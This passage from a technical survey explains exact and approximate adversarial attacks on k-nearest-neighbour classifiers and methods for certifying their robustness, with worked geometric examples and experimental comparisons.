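The argument also requires neighbouring cells to share whole facets. If one side of a cell bordered several others, as a long brick in a wall borders two short ones, crossing that side would open only one of them and the search could miss the rest. Jordan and colleagues call a collection of regions without such partial contacts a polyhedral complex, and order-k Voronoi cells form one. If crossing a facet replaces the voter p with q, the facet consists of the inputs for which p and q are equally far away, the other k − 1 voters are at least as close, and all remaining training points are at least as far. These conditions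 are the same from either cell, so the two cells share the whole facet.

The proof in GeoCert covers any ℓp norm, so the same search would work for ℓ∞ attacks, although GeoAdEx uses only Euclidean distance. In the example, the ℓ∞ distances to the first three facets are 0.5, 1 and 0.833. The search would cross the first facet and then stop at 0.833, which agrees with the exhaustive region-based search. The search also still works when pixel values are limited, because cutting all the cells with the same box leaves them sharing whole facets.

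To be exact, the search has to visit every cell that comes closer to z than ε*, which in the example means two of the four cells. With a large training set there can be a great many such cells, especially if the nearest point with a different prediction is far away or k is large. The hardness result of Barceló and colleagues applies to every exact method, including this one, so searching in a good order cannot remove k from the exponent in the worst case.

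For neural networks, Jordan and colleagues search fewer regions by adding a second term to each point's distance from the input. This term is a lower bound on how much farther the input would have to move before the label could change. They compute it from the network's confidence and a limit on how fast its output can vary. The search then avoids directions in which the network remains very confident. GeoAdEx orders facets by distance alone. A similar bound exists for k-NN, based on half the gap between the distances to the two classes, but if it were added, the distance to a facet would no longer be the solution of a convex quadratic program.

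### Finding the neighbouring cells

Most of the work is in step 5, because the attacker has to find a cell's facets. Sitawarin and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

The most direct approach is to compute the whole order-k Voronoi diagram in advance. The attacker can then reuse it for every test point, but computing it is feasible only for small data sets with few features.

A second way is to test the k(n − k) bisectors between a voter and a non-voter one by one. With k = 3 and 15,000 training points, the most used in the paper's experiments, each cell requires testing 44,991 bisectors.

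The remaining method shortens this list using the ordinary Voronoi diagram, with k = 1. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that a training point can replace one of the voters only if its order-1 cell borders the order-1 cell of at least one current voter. Suppose an input starts on the facet where a training point q is about to join the voters, and moves straight towards q. The circle centred on the input and passing through q shrinks as the input moves, and stays inside the original circle. The only training points in or on the original circle are q and the current voters, so the input's nearest neighbour is always one of these. The input must therefore enter q's order-1 cell from the order-1 cell of a current voter.

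The point q can replace a voter whose cell does not border its own. In the four-point example, the order-1 cells of a1 and b2 do not touch, but with k = 3 the smallest flip comes from b2 replacing a1. This is consistent with the theorem because b2's cell borders those of a2 and b1, which are also voters.

If no order-1 cell has more than ℓ neighbours, the attacker has at most k²ℓ bisectors to test. With k = 3 and ℓ = 10, that is 90 instead of 44,991. But in high dimensions an order-1 cell can border a large share of the other cells, and finding its neighbours takes a lot of computation. The third method then has no advantage over the second. Sitawarin and colleagues use the second for k = 1 and an approximation of the third for larger k.

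### Testing whether a bisector contains a facet

A bisector is an infinite hyperplane, and the cell may not reach it. The attacker tests this and computes the distance with the same quadratic program:

minimise ‖x − z‖² such that x lies in the cell and on the bisector.

If the program has a solution, the bisector is active, meaning it contains a facet, and the solution is the point on that facet closest to z. If no input satisfies all the constraints, the bisector is inactive.

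The second cell in the example, that of a1, a2 and b2, has an inactive bisector. The cell consists of the inputs with

x ≤ 1, y ≤ 0.5 and x − y ≥ 1.

The line y = 0.5 is the bisector of a2 and b1. On this line, the third constraint requires x ≥ 1.5, which contradicts the first. The line is 0.5 from z, closer than any real facet, so an attacker who skipped the test would get a badly wrong answer.

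GeoAdEx solves the dual of this program by greedy coordinate ascent, the method that Wang, Liu and colleagues used for one neighbour. When the constraints contradict each other, the dual objective has no upper limit. Here the constraints are y ≥ 0.5 (the relevant half of y = 0.5), x − y ≥ 1 and −x ≥ −1. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. If each constraint has the multiplier t, the left-hand sides cancel and the dual objective is 0.5t, which grows without limit as t increases.

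The solver cannot run forever to confirm this, so GeoAdEx makes three checks. The dual objective must settle quickly, the final point must satisfy the constraints, and each constraint with a positive multiplier must hold with equality. If any check fails, GeoAdEx treats the bisector as inactive. Whether the implementation is exact therefore depends on the solver's accuracy, since GeoAdEx could discard a real facet if the dual objective settles too slowly.

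### Discarding facets early

Once the attacker has a successful change of size ε, the search can ignore facets farther away than ε. In the example, the starting cell gives ε = 1, so the search can drop the facet at distance 1.118.

As with the quadratic programs for one neighbour, the attacker can skip a facet's program if the whole bisector is more than ε from z. Otherwise the attacker runs the solver, which can stop as soon as the lower bound from the dual exceeds ε. The same rule stops the solver on inactive bisectors, because their dual objective eventually exceeds any limit.

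If the queue empties before the search removes a wrong-label facet from it, the best change found so far is optimal, because the search has covered everything closer.

The filter that Contardo and colleagues use to remove distant training points has a stricter version, which computes how far each training point could be from an input that the attacker can reach. With Euclidean distance and no limits on the features, this version removes every training point more than 2ε + r from z, where r is the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour. GeoAdEx could use it and remain exact, but the filter may remove few points in high dimensions, where distances between points tend to be similar.

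### The approximate version

For k > 1, GeoAdEx replaces the order-1 neighbours of each voter with the m training points closest to that voter. This leaves at most k²m bisectors per cell, regardless of the size of the training set. The main experiments use m = 20, which gives a maximum of 180 bisectors for k = 3 and 980 for k = 7. The search is limited to 100 seconds per test point. It starts at z and uses the result of Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 gradient attack only as a first upper bound, to discard distant facets.

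The search can miss cells because the closest training points are not always the ones whose cells share a border. On a number line with A points at 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.7, a B point at −3 and a test point at 0, the nearest flip for k = 1 is at −1.5. But with m = 1, the search considers only the point closest to 0, which is 1, and then moves on to 1.9 and 2.7. It removes facets at 0.5, 1.45 and 2.3 and never checks to the left of 0. Unless another attack has already supplied a smaller upper bound, the last facet removed suggests that ε* is at least 2.3, when it is 1.5.

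The approximate version therefore does not guarantee that its answer is the smallest change, or that the distance to the last facet removed is a lower bound. An attacker who needs a lower bound has to run the exact version or use a separate verifier.

Leaving out training points also removes constraints from the quadratic programs, which makes cells look larger than they are. The computed distance to a facet can then be too small, or an inactive bisector can appear active. For the line y = 0.5, without the constraint x − y ≥ 1, the program would place a facet at (0, 0.5) with a B cell beyond it, and the search would return half the true distance.

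GeoAdEx prevents this by using all k(n − k) bisectors whenever a facet leads to a wrong label. Every successful change it reports is therefore real, and its size is a valid upper bound on ε*. Facets between cells with the right label don't get the full check, so a false one can waste time by leading the search into a cell that doesn't exist, but it can't produce a false success. Because the search only replaces its upper bound with a smaller one, it never returns a larger change than the gradient attack it started from.

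### Choosing m and the first upper bound

A larger m makes the search less likely to miss a nearby flip, but it takes longer to process each cell. Sitawarin and colleagues varied m on two data sets and counted how many of 100 test points reached the time limit:

| m | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 41 | 21 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
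| Covtype | 24 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The search times out most often at m = 5, when it has the least to do per cell, probably because it misses the closest wrong-label cells and keeps expanding into more distant ones until time runs out. Once m is large enough for the search to find the nearby cells, raising it further only adds work. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that each time limit has its own best m, and that a longer limit always helps.

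The drop at small m is large on both data sets. The rise at large m is much less certain. The Diabetes count goes from 10 to 17 and the Covtype count from 3 to 5, and with 100 test points these increases could be largely chance. Even at the best setting, the search ran out of time on a tenth of the Diabetes test points, although that training set has only 568 points and 8 features.

Using the gradient attack's upper bound shortened the total running time on all seven data sets tested with k = 3. Most of the savings were small, the smallest being 2%. On Covtype, the time for 100 points fell from 1,163 to 561 seconds. The largest saving, 75%, was on Fourclass, which has only two features. The upper bound also reduced the number of Fourclass points that timed out from 43 to 4.

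These two large reductions in running time have more to do with the approximation than with faster geometry. When the approximate search misses the nearest wrong-label cell and has no upper bound, it keeps searching. With an upper bound, it discards all facets beyond that distance, so the queue soon empties and the search returns the gradient attack's change. A short running time can therefore mean that GeoAdEx has not improved on the gradient attack's result.

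The attacker must also decide how long to run the gradient attack. On the Diabetes data, GeoAdEx gave about the best results for a given total running time when the gradient attack took between 4% and 35% of that time. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest starting with 10% to 20%, or stopping the gradient attack once it no longer makes much progress. Other fast attacks, including QP-greedy, would work equally well in its place.

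### Other exact searches

Several later methods also find or certify the exact distance, without searching outwards cell by cell. For example, Magagnini and De Leone use optimisation models, as do Contardo and colleagues. The verifier of Ranzato and colleagues divides the space into hypercubes and uses a graph that records which training points can be closer than which others.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives efficient ways to compute exact minimal changes, and lower bounds on them, for classifiers that work like 1-NN but keep only a set of representative points. It covers several measures of change, including LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person.

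Sitawarin and colleagues suggest speeding up the outward search by merging neighbouring cells that have the right label. If the attacker can prove that a larger region contains no wrong-label cell, the search can cross it in one step and skip the facets inside. They also propose running the distance calculations in parallel and extending the search to decision trees and random forests.

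## Formal verification: proving that no small change works

A failed attack doesn't show that a test point is safe, so proving that no change up to a given size works requires a verifier. The outward search of Sitawarin and colleagues gives such a proof when it stops early, but its exact version may have to solve thousands of quadratic programs for every cell it visits. Other verifiers avoid most of this work by comparing distances between points.

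### How large a change is safe, and is this one?

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of neural networks with built-in robustness guarantees, distinguishes certification from verification. Certification returns a safe radius for a test point, while verification checks whether a given radius is safe. Researchers use the two words inconsistently, and many use "verifier" for a program that does either task.

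A safe radius of 0.8 also answers the second question for every radius up to 0.8. Finding a safe radius with a verifier takes bisection, which tests one radius, then a larger one if the answer is yes or a smaller one if it is no. If ε* is known to lie between 0 and 2, ten tests narrow it to an interval about 0.002 wide. This requires a verifier whose "no" is as reliable as its "yes", which many verifiers are not.

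### Sound and complete

A sound verifier never certifies a radius within which some change flips the label. A program that ran the straight-line attack and certified any radius within which the attack found nothing would not be sound. In the four-point example with k = 1, the attack's smallest successful change has size 1.414, so the program would certify a radius of 1.3. That certificate would be false, because the label flips just beyond (1, 0.5), at a distance of 1.118.

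A complete verifier certifies every safe radius. The half-gap rule is sound but not complete. It guarantees a radius of only 0.414 for the same test point, so it can't certify a radius of 1, even though no change of that size alters the prediction.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Soundness matters more in practice, because an unsound certificate gives false assurance, while an incomplete verifier only makes the classifier look less robust than it is. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that current research concentrates on incomplete methods because complete verification is so hard for neural networks.

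When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to certify a point, an attack may find a small change that works, which proves that the point is not robust. If the attack also fails, the point remains undecided. A verifier that is both sound and complete leaves no undecided points.

### A lower bound from bisectors

Wang and colleagues build a sound lower bound from the distances to bisectors that they also use to skip quadratic programs. Each distance is the dual bound with a single non-zero multiplier, so they needn't solve any program. For a wrong-class point q and a true-class point p, it is

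C(p, q) = max(‖z − q‖² − ‖z − p‖², 0) / (2‖q − p‖).

The value is zero if z is already on q's side of the bisector. To make q the nearest training point, the attacker has to cross the bisectors between q and all the true-class points, including the farthest one. The attacker is free to choose q, so the bound for the classifier is the smallest of these farthest distances:

ε* ≥ min over wrong-class q of (max over true-class p of C(p, q)).

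In the four-point example, the distances from z to the bisectors are:

| Wrong-class point | Bisector with a1 | Bisector with a2 | Farther of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b2 | 0.949 | 1.118 | 1.118 |

The lower bound is therefore 1, while the true adversarial distance is 1.118. The bound is too low because it is calculated from each bisector separately, and a move of size 1 crosses only one of the two that matter for b1. Using a second multiplier in the program for b1 raises the bound to the exact value, 1.118. Wang and colleagues point out that each subproblem can be improved this way, though this takes more computation.

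Even with one multiplier, the bound is never worse than the half-gap rule. The numerator of C(p, q) is the difference between the two distances times their sum, and ‖q − p‖ is at most that sum by the triangle inequality, so C(p, q) is at least half the difference. The bound can also be much better than the half-gap rule. In the two-point example with h = 10, the half-gap rule guarantees only 0.099, while the distance to the bisector is 1, which equals ε*.

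In the tests on real images with k = 1, the mean bound was only 8% below the exact mean on MNIST and 5% below it on Fashion-MNIST.

The same approach works for ℓ∞ changes. The formula for the distance to a bisector then divides by the ℓ1 length of q − p instead of the Euclidean length, because the attacker can change every coordinate by r at once. In the example, this gives a lower bound of 0.833, while the true ℓ∞ distance is 1.

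### The bound for more neighbours

With two classes and odd k, the attacker needs m = (k + 1)/2 wrong-class points among the k nearest, which leaves room for at most m − 1 true-class points, as in the quadratic programs.

For a single wrong-class point q, the attacker can leave at most m − 1 bisectors uncrossed. Leaving out the farthest ones helps most, so the change must be at least as large as the m-th largest value of C(p, q). Call this value D(q). The attacker needs m different wrong-class points, and the easiest choice is the m points with the smallest values of D. The change must satisfy the requirement for all of them, which gives

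ε* ≥ the m-th smallest value of D(q).

For k = 1, m is 1 and the formula reduces to the previous one. For k = 3, m is 2. In the example, the second-largest distance is 0.5 for b1 and 0.949 for b2, and the second-smallest of these two values is 0.949. The true distance is 1.

The bound is slightly below the true distance here because it can leave out a different true-class point for each wrong-class point. It leaves out a1 for b1 and a2 for b2, but if both B points vote, only one A point can. Leaving out the same point for both would give 1.118 for a1 and 1 for a2, so the bound would rise to 1, the true distance. But finding the best common choice means searching through combinations of points again. The simpler formula avoids this search, and Wang and colleagues note that its running time doesn't depend on k.

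They tested it on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8, using 100 correctly classified test images. The table compares the mean lower bound with the mean size of the changes found by QP-greedy, their attack for several neighbours:

| k | Lower bound | Upper bound from QP-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

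The upper bound is 10% above the lower bound with one neighbour (k = 1) and 73% above it with nine (k = 9). Wang and colleagues call the bounds tight, which is fair for k = 1 but generous for k = 9. As k grows, the lower bound falls slightly and the upper bound rises, so we can't tell from these figures whether using more neighbours makes the classifier more robust.

With more than two classes, the verifier can treat all the wrong labels as one. This is still sound, because the true class wins if it has more than half of the votes. The bound may become more conservative, since the true class can win with fewer votes when the remaining votes are split between several labels.

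### Comparing ranges of distances

The tool NAVe, short for "kNN Abstract Verifier", takes a set of changed inputs and returns every label that the classifier might give to any of them. If it returns only one label, none of those changes can flip the prediction.

NAVe uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. It runs a modified version of the classifier once on a description of the whole set of inputs, instead of running the classifier on each input separately. The description covers every input and outcome that can occur, which makes the verifier sound. It may also include some that can't occur, which is why the verifier can be incomplete.

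The simplest description is a box, which has an interval for every feature. An ℓ∞ limit of r gives exactly such a box. In the four-point example with r = 0.5, both coordinates range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the squared distances to the training points have these ranges:

| Training point | At z | Smallest in the box | Largest in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 2.25 | 6.5 |
| a2 | 5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
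| b1 | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| b2 | 10 | 6.5 | 14.5 |

NAVe treats one training point as certainly closer than another only if its whole range lies below the other's. The ranges for a1 and b1 overlap between 4.5 and 6.5, so with k = 1 NAVe can't rule out b1 as the nearest neighbour. It returns both labels, although no ℓ∞ change smaller than 1 flips this input's label.

Each range is exact, because some input in the box reaches each end of it. The error comes from comparing extremes that belong to different inputs. The squared distance to a1 reaches 6.5 only at the bottom corners of the box, while the squared distance to b1 falls to 4.5 only at the top right corner. At any input (x, y), the squared distance to b1 exceeds that to a1 by 4 − 4x, which is at least 2 everywhere in the box.

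For this test point, the interval comparison with k = 1 works only for radii below 1/3. Above that, the ranges for a1 and b1 overlap.

### Counting certain and possible votes

For larger k, NAVe has to turn these ranges into a result for the vote:

1. Compute the range of distances from the set of changed inputs to every training point, and sort the points by the lower ends of their ranges.
2. Take the first k points. If every remaining point with a different label is certainly farther away, count a certain vote for the point's label. Otherwise count a possible vote.
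3. Add possible votes for later points that could still be among the k nearest.
4. Use the fact that there are exactly k votes to raise the minimum number for each label where possible.
5. Return every label that might still win.

Step 4 can settle votes that look undecided. Suppose k = 7, one label has between two and four votes, and the other has between one and three. The maximums add up to seven, so the result must be four to three.

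The count also loses precision because it stores a separate range for each label, so it can't record, for example, that one label gains a vote only when another loses one. In the four-point example with k = 3, the interval version stops certifying at a radius of about 0.214, while the true ℓ∞ distance is 0.833.

### Zonotopes keep track of shared changes

NAVe can also represent the changed inputs as a zonotope, in which each feature is a fixed value plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1. In the example with r = 0.5, the features are x = 0.5e₁ and y = 0.5e₂. The same symbols appear in the distances to different training points, so part of the change cancels when the verifier subtracts one distance from another.

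The squared distance to b1 is 8 − 2e₁ − 2e₂ + x² + y², and the squared distance to a1 is 4 − 2e₂ + x² + y². Subtracting the linear parts leaves 4 − 2e₁, which is at least 2. The squares would also cancel in exact algebra, as they do in the formula for a bisector, but a zonotope can represent only linear expressions, so it replaces the squares in each distance with new, unrelated symbols. In the worst case, these symbols reduce the difference from 2 to 1.5, which is still positive, so a1 is certainly closer than b1. The same calculation gives 1.5 for b2, so the label provably stays A for k = 1.

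Zonotopes are usually more precise than boxes, but not always. Suppose two training points with different labels lie at 0 and 4.1 on a number line, and the input can be anywhere from 0 to 2. The squared distance is at most 4 to the first point and at least 4.41 to the second, so comparing the intervals proves that the first is always closer. The zonotope version fails to certify the label because the true difference can be as small as 0.41, and the error from using a separate symbol for each square can exceed that.

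A box of half-width r contains every ℓ2 change of size up to r, so a certificate for the box covers those changes too. But checking the whole box may be very conservative, because its corners are much farther than r from the centre. With 784 features, they are 28r away. A verifier can fail on the box even when every ℓ2 change of size up to r is harmless.

### How much NAVe could certify

NAVe's developers tested it on seven data sets with all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They used k = 1, 3, 5 and 7, ranked neighbours by either Euclidean or ℓ1 distance, and tried ℓ∞ radii from 0.001 to 0.1, or 0.05 for one data set. The zonotope version certified more than 80% of test points, for every k and both distances, up to these radii:

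| Data set | Radius |
|---|---|
| Australian | 0.1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 |
| Fourclass | 0.03 |
| Pendigits | 0.03 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 |
| Letter | 0.005 |
| Satimage | 0.005 |

These shares count all predictions that can't change, including wrong ones. On the diabetes data, k-NN labelled about 70% of test points correctly. At radii up to 0.005, more than 80% of predictions were certified as stable, but about 60% were certified as both stable and correct. On the Australian data at a radius of 0.001, every prediction was stable, so the only points not certified as robust were those that k-NN mislabelled even with unchanged inputs.

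The radii for the last three data sets may be low because the classifier is fragile there or because NAVe is too imprecise to certify many safe points. On the diabetes data, fragility is at least part of the cause, since the exact ℓ∞ distances that Yang and colleagues computed for k = 1 averaged only 0.035, compared with 0.151 on the Australian data. NAVe's developers suspect that the size of the Letter training set worsens NAVe's results, because more training points mean more overlapping ranges.

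The tests ran on a cloud machine with one processor and 1 GB of memory. The longest average time was about four minutes per input, for the Compas data set, which grows from 10 to 370 features when its categories are converted to numbers.

The usual conversion gives each such category its own feature, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. A box around these features also contains impossible inputs that belong to several categories or to half of one. NAVe avoids this by splitting the set of changed inputs into one part for each category and combining the labels it finds. If only categories may change, this amounts to checking every case, and the result is exact. On the Compas data set, an average of 64.7% of predictions stayed the same whatever value the "race" feature took, and on the German data set, 83.8% stayed the same whatever the gender. However, the number of parts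 multiplies with every additional category feature.

NAVe's interval ranges also cover the case where the input stays fixed and every training point moves by up to r. However, most certificates against data poisoning need separate methods, such as the one in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*.

### An exact verifier for any number of neighbours

Ranzato and colleagues aim to certify the safe points that earlier verifiers miss. Their sound and complete method splits the hypercube of permitted changes into smaller hypercubes and compares the training points using an adversarial proximity precedence graph.

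The nodes of this graph are the training points, and its edges record their relative closeness to the inputs in the hypercube. The verifier follows paths of k points that respect these relations. Each path is a possible list of the k nearest neighbours, and the verifier collects the labels that win the vote. If all the paths give the same label, the prediction is stable.

Under Euclidean distance, a verifier can compare two training points over a whole hypercube without any loss of precision. Because the squares cancel, the difference between the two squared distances is linear in the input, and a linear function is smallest at a corner. A point p is closer than q throughout a hypercube with centre c and half-width r exactly when

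(p − q) · c − ½(‖p‖² − ‖q‖²) > r‖p − q‖₁.

In the four-point example with r = 0.5, this test shows that a1 is always closer than both B points and that a2 is always closer than b2. With k = 1, the nearest neighbour must be a1 or a2, so the label is A. With k = 3, B could win only if both B points were among the three nearest, leaving out an A point. That can't happen, because both A points are always closer than b2. The test therefore certifies this radius for both values of k, while the interval version of NAVe certifies it for neither.

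Comparing points in pairs is still not always enough. At r = 0.9 with k = 1, b2 is never the nearest neighbour in the square, because a1 or a2 is at least as close to every input. Pairwise comparisons can't rule b2 out, though, because no single training point is closer than b2 throughout the square. In particular, b2 is closer than a1 to inputs near the bottom right corner and closer than a2 to inputs near the top right corner.

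Splitting the square along the line y = 0 resolves this. Every point in the upper half is closer to a1 than to b2, and every point in the lower half is closer to a2 than to b2. All points in both halves are closer to a1 than to b1. The nearest neighbour therefore belongs to class A throughout the square, so the whole square is certified.

Splitting works in general because the order of the training points changes less within a small hypercube than within a large one. If every input in the original hypercube is strictly on the safe side of the decision boundary, the verifier can always prove this by splitting the hypercube into small enough pieces. If part of the hypercube lies beyond the boundary, some piece will eventually lie entirely beyond it, which proves that a flip exists. Only a hypercube that just touches the boundary could require endless splitting, so an exact verifier needs a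 rule for ties.

Halving a hypercube along each of its d features produces 2^d pieces. With 25 features, that is more than 33.5 million pieces, and some may need splitting again. A verifier can save work by splitting only where the pairwise comparisons leave the label undecided.

The number of paths can grow quickly too. If 20 training points could appear in any order, there would be 391 million possible paths of seven points. In practice, the precedence relations rule out many of these paths, and they work best when the permitted changes are small compared with the distances between training points. Certificates are also easiest to obtain in that setting.

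Ranzato and colleagues report that, on widely used data sets, their method certifies significantly more points than earlier ones and remains scalable. It can only add points that the earlier methods left undecided. NAVe had already certified more than 80% of the Australian test points at every radius tested, so an exact verifier could add fewer than 20 percentage points there. Data sets where NAVe certified a smaller share leave more room for improvement, unless small changes really can flip the classification of the remaining points.

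For k = 1 under Euclidean distance, the linear programs of Wang and colleagues already determine exactly, and in polynomial time, whether an ℓ∞ radius is safe. The newer method therefore helps mainly when k is larger, because the number of linear programs then grows with the number of combinations of neighbours.

### Learning a distance that is easier to certify

A verifier can measure how robust a classifier is, and the same formulas can help make it more robust. One way is to change how the classifier measures distance. Under a Mahalanobis distance, the squared distance between x and p is (x − p)ᵀM(x − p), where the matrix M determines how much each feature and each combination of features counts. The bisectors remain flat, and the distance from z to the bisector of p and q becomes

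(d²(z, q) − d²(z, p)) / (2‖M(q − p)‖),

where d is the new distance and the size of the attacker's change is still Euclidean.

The choice of M can greatly affect the adversarial distance. Suppose the classifier in the four-point example weights squared vertical differences three times as heavily as squared horizontal ones. The squared distances from z are then 12 to a1, 7 to a2, 16 to b1 and 12 to b2, so the 1-NN label is still A. But the label now flips at (0.357, 0.357), which reduces the adversarial distance from 1.118 to 0.505. The bisector bound also falls, from 1 to 0.411.

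Because the bound has an explicit formula, a training algorithm can adjust M by gradient steps to increase it. The 2020 work on learned distances, in which a popular learning method proved far more fragile than plain Euclidean distance, uses this bound as a training goal. After training, anyone can compute the bound to certify predictions made with the learned distance.

*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* trains distances that vary from place to place, and uses a form of the half-gap rule instead. For one neighbour, the prediction can't change as long as

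2κ‖δ‖ < (distance to the nearest point of any other class) − (distance to the nearest point of the predicted class),

where κ limits how fast a distance can change as the input moves. Training includes a term that widens this gap, relative to the distances themselves, on the training points. Simply multiplying all the distances by ten would not help, because κ would also be ten times as large.

This rule is simple but more conservative. For the distance with the heavier vertical weight, κ is √3 and the rule guarantees a radius of 0.236, compared with 0.411 from the bisectors and a true value of 0.505. Wider gaps on the training points don't guarantee anything about a new input, so the rule has to be checked again for each one.

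## How close the attacks come to the true distance

When the classifier uses one neighbour, researchers can use the exact method to measure how far an attack overshoots the true distance. With three or more neighbours, the exact distance is rarely available on real data. Researchers instead compare the size of an attack's changes with a verifier's lower bounds or with the changes that other attacks find, though both comparisons are easy to misread.

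### Mean size and accuracy at a fixed radius

One way to judge how close an attack comes is to compare the mean size of its changes with the mean of the verifier's lower bounds. The mean adversarial distance lies between the two if both use the same test points and the same measure of size, and the attack succeeds on every point. Suppose two test points have adversarial distances of 1 and 3, and an attack finds a change of size 1.2 for the first but fails on the second. Leaving out the failure gives an average of 1.2, while the true mean is 2. Wang and colleagues tuned all their attacks to a 100% success rate for this reason.

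The other measure fixes a radius and counts test points. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 points correctly, an attack changes the label of 30 of those within the radius, and a verifier certifies 50, then accuracy under attack is 65% and certified accuracy is 50%. The true figure lies between them, with 15 points undecided. A failed attack is not a problem for this measure, because the point still counts as correct. But the result depends on the radius. At a very small radius, even a poor attack and a poor verifier give nearly the same figure, because almost no labels change and almost all points are easy to certify.

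Certificates and attacks often measure perturbations in different norms, which makes the bracket around the true distance much wider. With 14 features, a point whose ℓ∞ adversarial distance is exactly 0.1 can have an ℓ2 distance anywhere from 0.1 to 0.374. Most of the gap between an ℓ2 attack and an ℓ∞ certificate may therefore come from converting between norms.

### Ranking two classifiers

Proving that one classifier is more robust than another at a given radius requires showing that the first's certified accuracy exceeds the second's accuracy under attack. Comparing two attack results isn't enough, because the attack may work better on one of the classifiers.

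Wang and colleagues' 2019 comparison of 1-NN with a small neural network passes this test. On MNIST, the 1-NN classifier's verified error is 27.06%, far below the 81.68% that the attack alone proved for the network. The verifier certified none of the network's images, but the 18% left undecided don't affect the ranking. On Fashion-MNIST, the margin is less than four percentage points.

At the time of this result, researchers could already train a network with a verification bound to make its predictions easier to certify, and a network with a verified error of 100% probably had no such training. Nearest-neighbour methods still stayed competitive on MNIST for some years. In 2022, *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* reported state-of-the-art results on MNIST for deterministic ℓ2 certificates, which hold with certainty rather than with high probability.

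### The gap from one neighbour to nine

For several neighbours, the most informative pairs of bounds come from the test on MNIST 0s and 8s, where the gap between the lower bound and QP-greedy's changes widens as k grows. Wang and colleagues also ran the straight-line and class-mean attacks. Dividing each attack's mean by the mean lower bound gives:

| k | QP-greedy | Straight line | Class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
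| 1 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.67 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 1.77 | 2.36 |
| 7 | 1.66 | 1.86 | 2.37 |
| 9 | 1.73 | 1.91 | 2.37 |

These ratios are worst cases. At k = 9, QP-greedy's true excess could be anything from nothing to 73%.

The attacks give conflicting evidence on whether more neighbours make the classifier more robust. QP-greedy and the straight-line attack need larger changes as k grows, but the change the class-mean attack needs falls slightly, from 5.282 to 5.176. The class-mean attack moves the input along the same line whatever k is, so it measures roughly where the boundary crosses that line. The other two attacks must choose a larger group of target points as k grows, and some of their increase may come from poor choices of these points.

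### Which of the two bounds is loose?

A gap between an attack's result and a verifier's lower bound doesn't show which of the two is inaccurate. For example, suppose a 1-NN classifier has one A point at (0, 2) and one B point at (2, 2), and the test point is at the origin. The straight-line attack flips the label at (1, 1), a change of size 1.414. The bisector is the line x = 1, so the verifier's lower bound is 1. The true distance is also 1, so the whole gap comes from the attack's overestimate.

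Adding an A point at (2, 0) raises the true distance to 1.414. The new point's bisector with the B point is the line y = 1, so the attacker now has to move at least 1 up as well as at least 1 to the right. The attack still finds 1.414, and the verifier still gives 1 because it checks one bisector at a time. The gap between them is the same as before, but it is now entirely due to the verifier's figure being too low.

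For k = 1 on real images, the exact distances show how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the verifier. For QP-1, the attack that solves a single quadratic program, the verifier accounts for about three quarters of the gap on MNIST and about four fifths on Fashion-MNIST.

When the classifier uses more neighbours, a better attack can show that an older one made larger changes than necessary. On a 25-feature version of two Fashion-MNIST classes, QP-greedy's mean change was 9% larger than the smallest mean any attack found at k = 3, 15% at k = 5 and 21% at k = 7. Its true errors could be larger, because the better attack may overshoot too. If QP-greedy behaves similarly on 0s and 8s, a substantial part of the growing gap there comes from the attack. The verifier also contributes, but nobody has measured how much.

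### Four attacks on seven data sets

Sitawarin and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison of attacks for k > 1. They ran GeoAdEx, the 2020 gradient attack, QP-greedy and the approximate region-based attack on 100 random test points from each of seven data sets, and repeated everything ten times with new random splits into training and test data. The Gaussian data are synthetic, and fmnist06 is the two-class Fashion-MNIST set just mentioned. The table gives the mean ℓ2 sizes for k = 3:

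| Data set | Training points | Features | Classes | GeoAdEx | Gradient | QP-greedy | Region-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 490 | 14 | 2 | 0.365 | 0.424 | 0.447 | 0.466 |
| Covtype | 2,000 | 54 | 7 | 0.145 | 0.193 | 0.213 | 0.239 |
| Diabetes | 568 | 8 | 2 | 0.079 | 0.106 | 0.116 | 0.139 |
| Fourclass | 662 | 2 | 2 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.121 |
| Gaussian | 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.083 | 0.114 |
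| Letters | 15,000 | 16 | 26 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.122 | 0.137 |
| fmnist06 | 12,000 | 25 | 2 | 0.151 | 0.155 | 0.164 | 0.177 |

The three older attacks finish in the same order on every data set for k = 3, 5 and 7: gradient, then QP-greedy, then region-based. GeoAdEx beats them all on all seven data sets for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four for k = 7. Its closest rival is always the gradient attack, which also supplies its first upper bound. So the comparison with the best rival measures how much the outward search adds to a gradient attack:

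| Data set | Reduction, k = 3 | Reduction, k = 5 | Reduction, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 14.0% | 2.9% | −0.5% |
| Covtype | 25.0% | 18.6% | 14.8% |
| Diabetes | 25.5% | 16.0% | 4.5% |
| Fourclass | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian | 3.6% | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Letters | 3.3% | 0.4% | −2.1% |
| fmnist06 | 2.9% | 1.0% | −1.8% |
| Average | 11% | 8% | 4% |

(These percentages follow from the printed means. Two of the ratios printed in the paper, for Fourclass at k = 5 and Gaussian at k = 7, don't quite match them.)

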